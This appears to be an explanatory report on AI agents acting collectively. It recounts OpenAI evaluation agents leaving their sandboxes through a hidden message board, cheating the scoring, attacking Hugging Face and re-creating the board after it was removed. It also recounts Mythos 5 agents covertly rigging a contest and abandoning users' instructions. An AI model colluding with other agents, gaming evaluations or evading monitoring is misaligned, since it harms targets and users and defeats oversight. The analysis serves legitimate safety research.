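A truce can also be bad for the people the agents work for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest between the three languages and let the winner keep the program. One agent privately looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents settled their dispute without asking which language the users would have preferred.

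### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how a test can fail to describe a group of agents because its designers don't expect the agents to form one. In July 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, each in a separate sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain its actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. The agents had found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted several days.

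Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat throughout the evaluation, and that they then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheating.

This happened when the agents themselves changed how much they saw of one another, and it didn't require any change in their ability or task. Tests of isolated agents describe the interaction regime that OpenAI had planned, but the agents left that regime once they could share their discoveries.

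Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a certain exploit. A test of 20 separate agents would reveal it only 2% of the time, but among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one discovers it is 70%. Usually only one or two of the 1,200 will have it if they are isolated, whereas all of them can use it if they share a message board.

Anderson summarises the account that OpenAI's own researchers gave at a security conference in August. The agents' recorded reasoning shows them using exploits others had shared, and at least one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack. OpenAI had cleared the original message board without detecting it, and the agents later set it up again. The company had also disabled its monitoring systems for these evaluations and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the incident is a poor guide to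 how often agents with ordinary safeguards would do this.

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, goes further and argues that the group worsened its members' behaviour. He thinks the behaviour spread from one agent to the next, with agents that might have stopped by themselves continuing because their peers had already begun. He acknowledges that the agents that joined the message board may have been the ones most willing to attack anyway, since agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

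A controlled experiment could help separate these explanations. Some agents could receive the technical discoveries without learning that their peers had made them, and others could see that their peers were cheating but not how. If only the discoveries increased cheating, the group mainly gave its members new abilities. If seeing peers cheat was enough to increase cheating, Anderson's interpretation would be more convincing.

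The problem may extend beyond OpenAI's models. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs through public code repositories, although he considers that case less serious. OpenAI trains agents to work under a coordinator, and Anderson suspects Anthropic does too, in which case the shared training method could explain both cases.

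Anderson also predicts that such groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, because an agent with larger goals has more reason to recruit others. OpenAI's agents provide little support for this, since they stayed focused on their evaluation for days, even with hundreds of participants. Anderson calls the evidence mixed but expects the tendency to strengthen, because more capable agents will need help only with their most ambitious goals.
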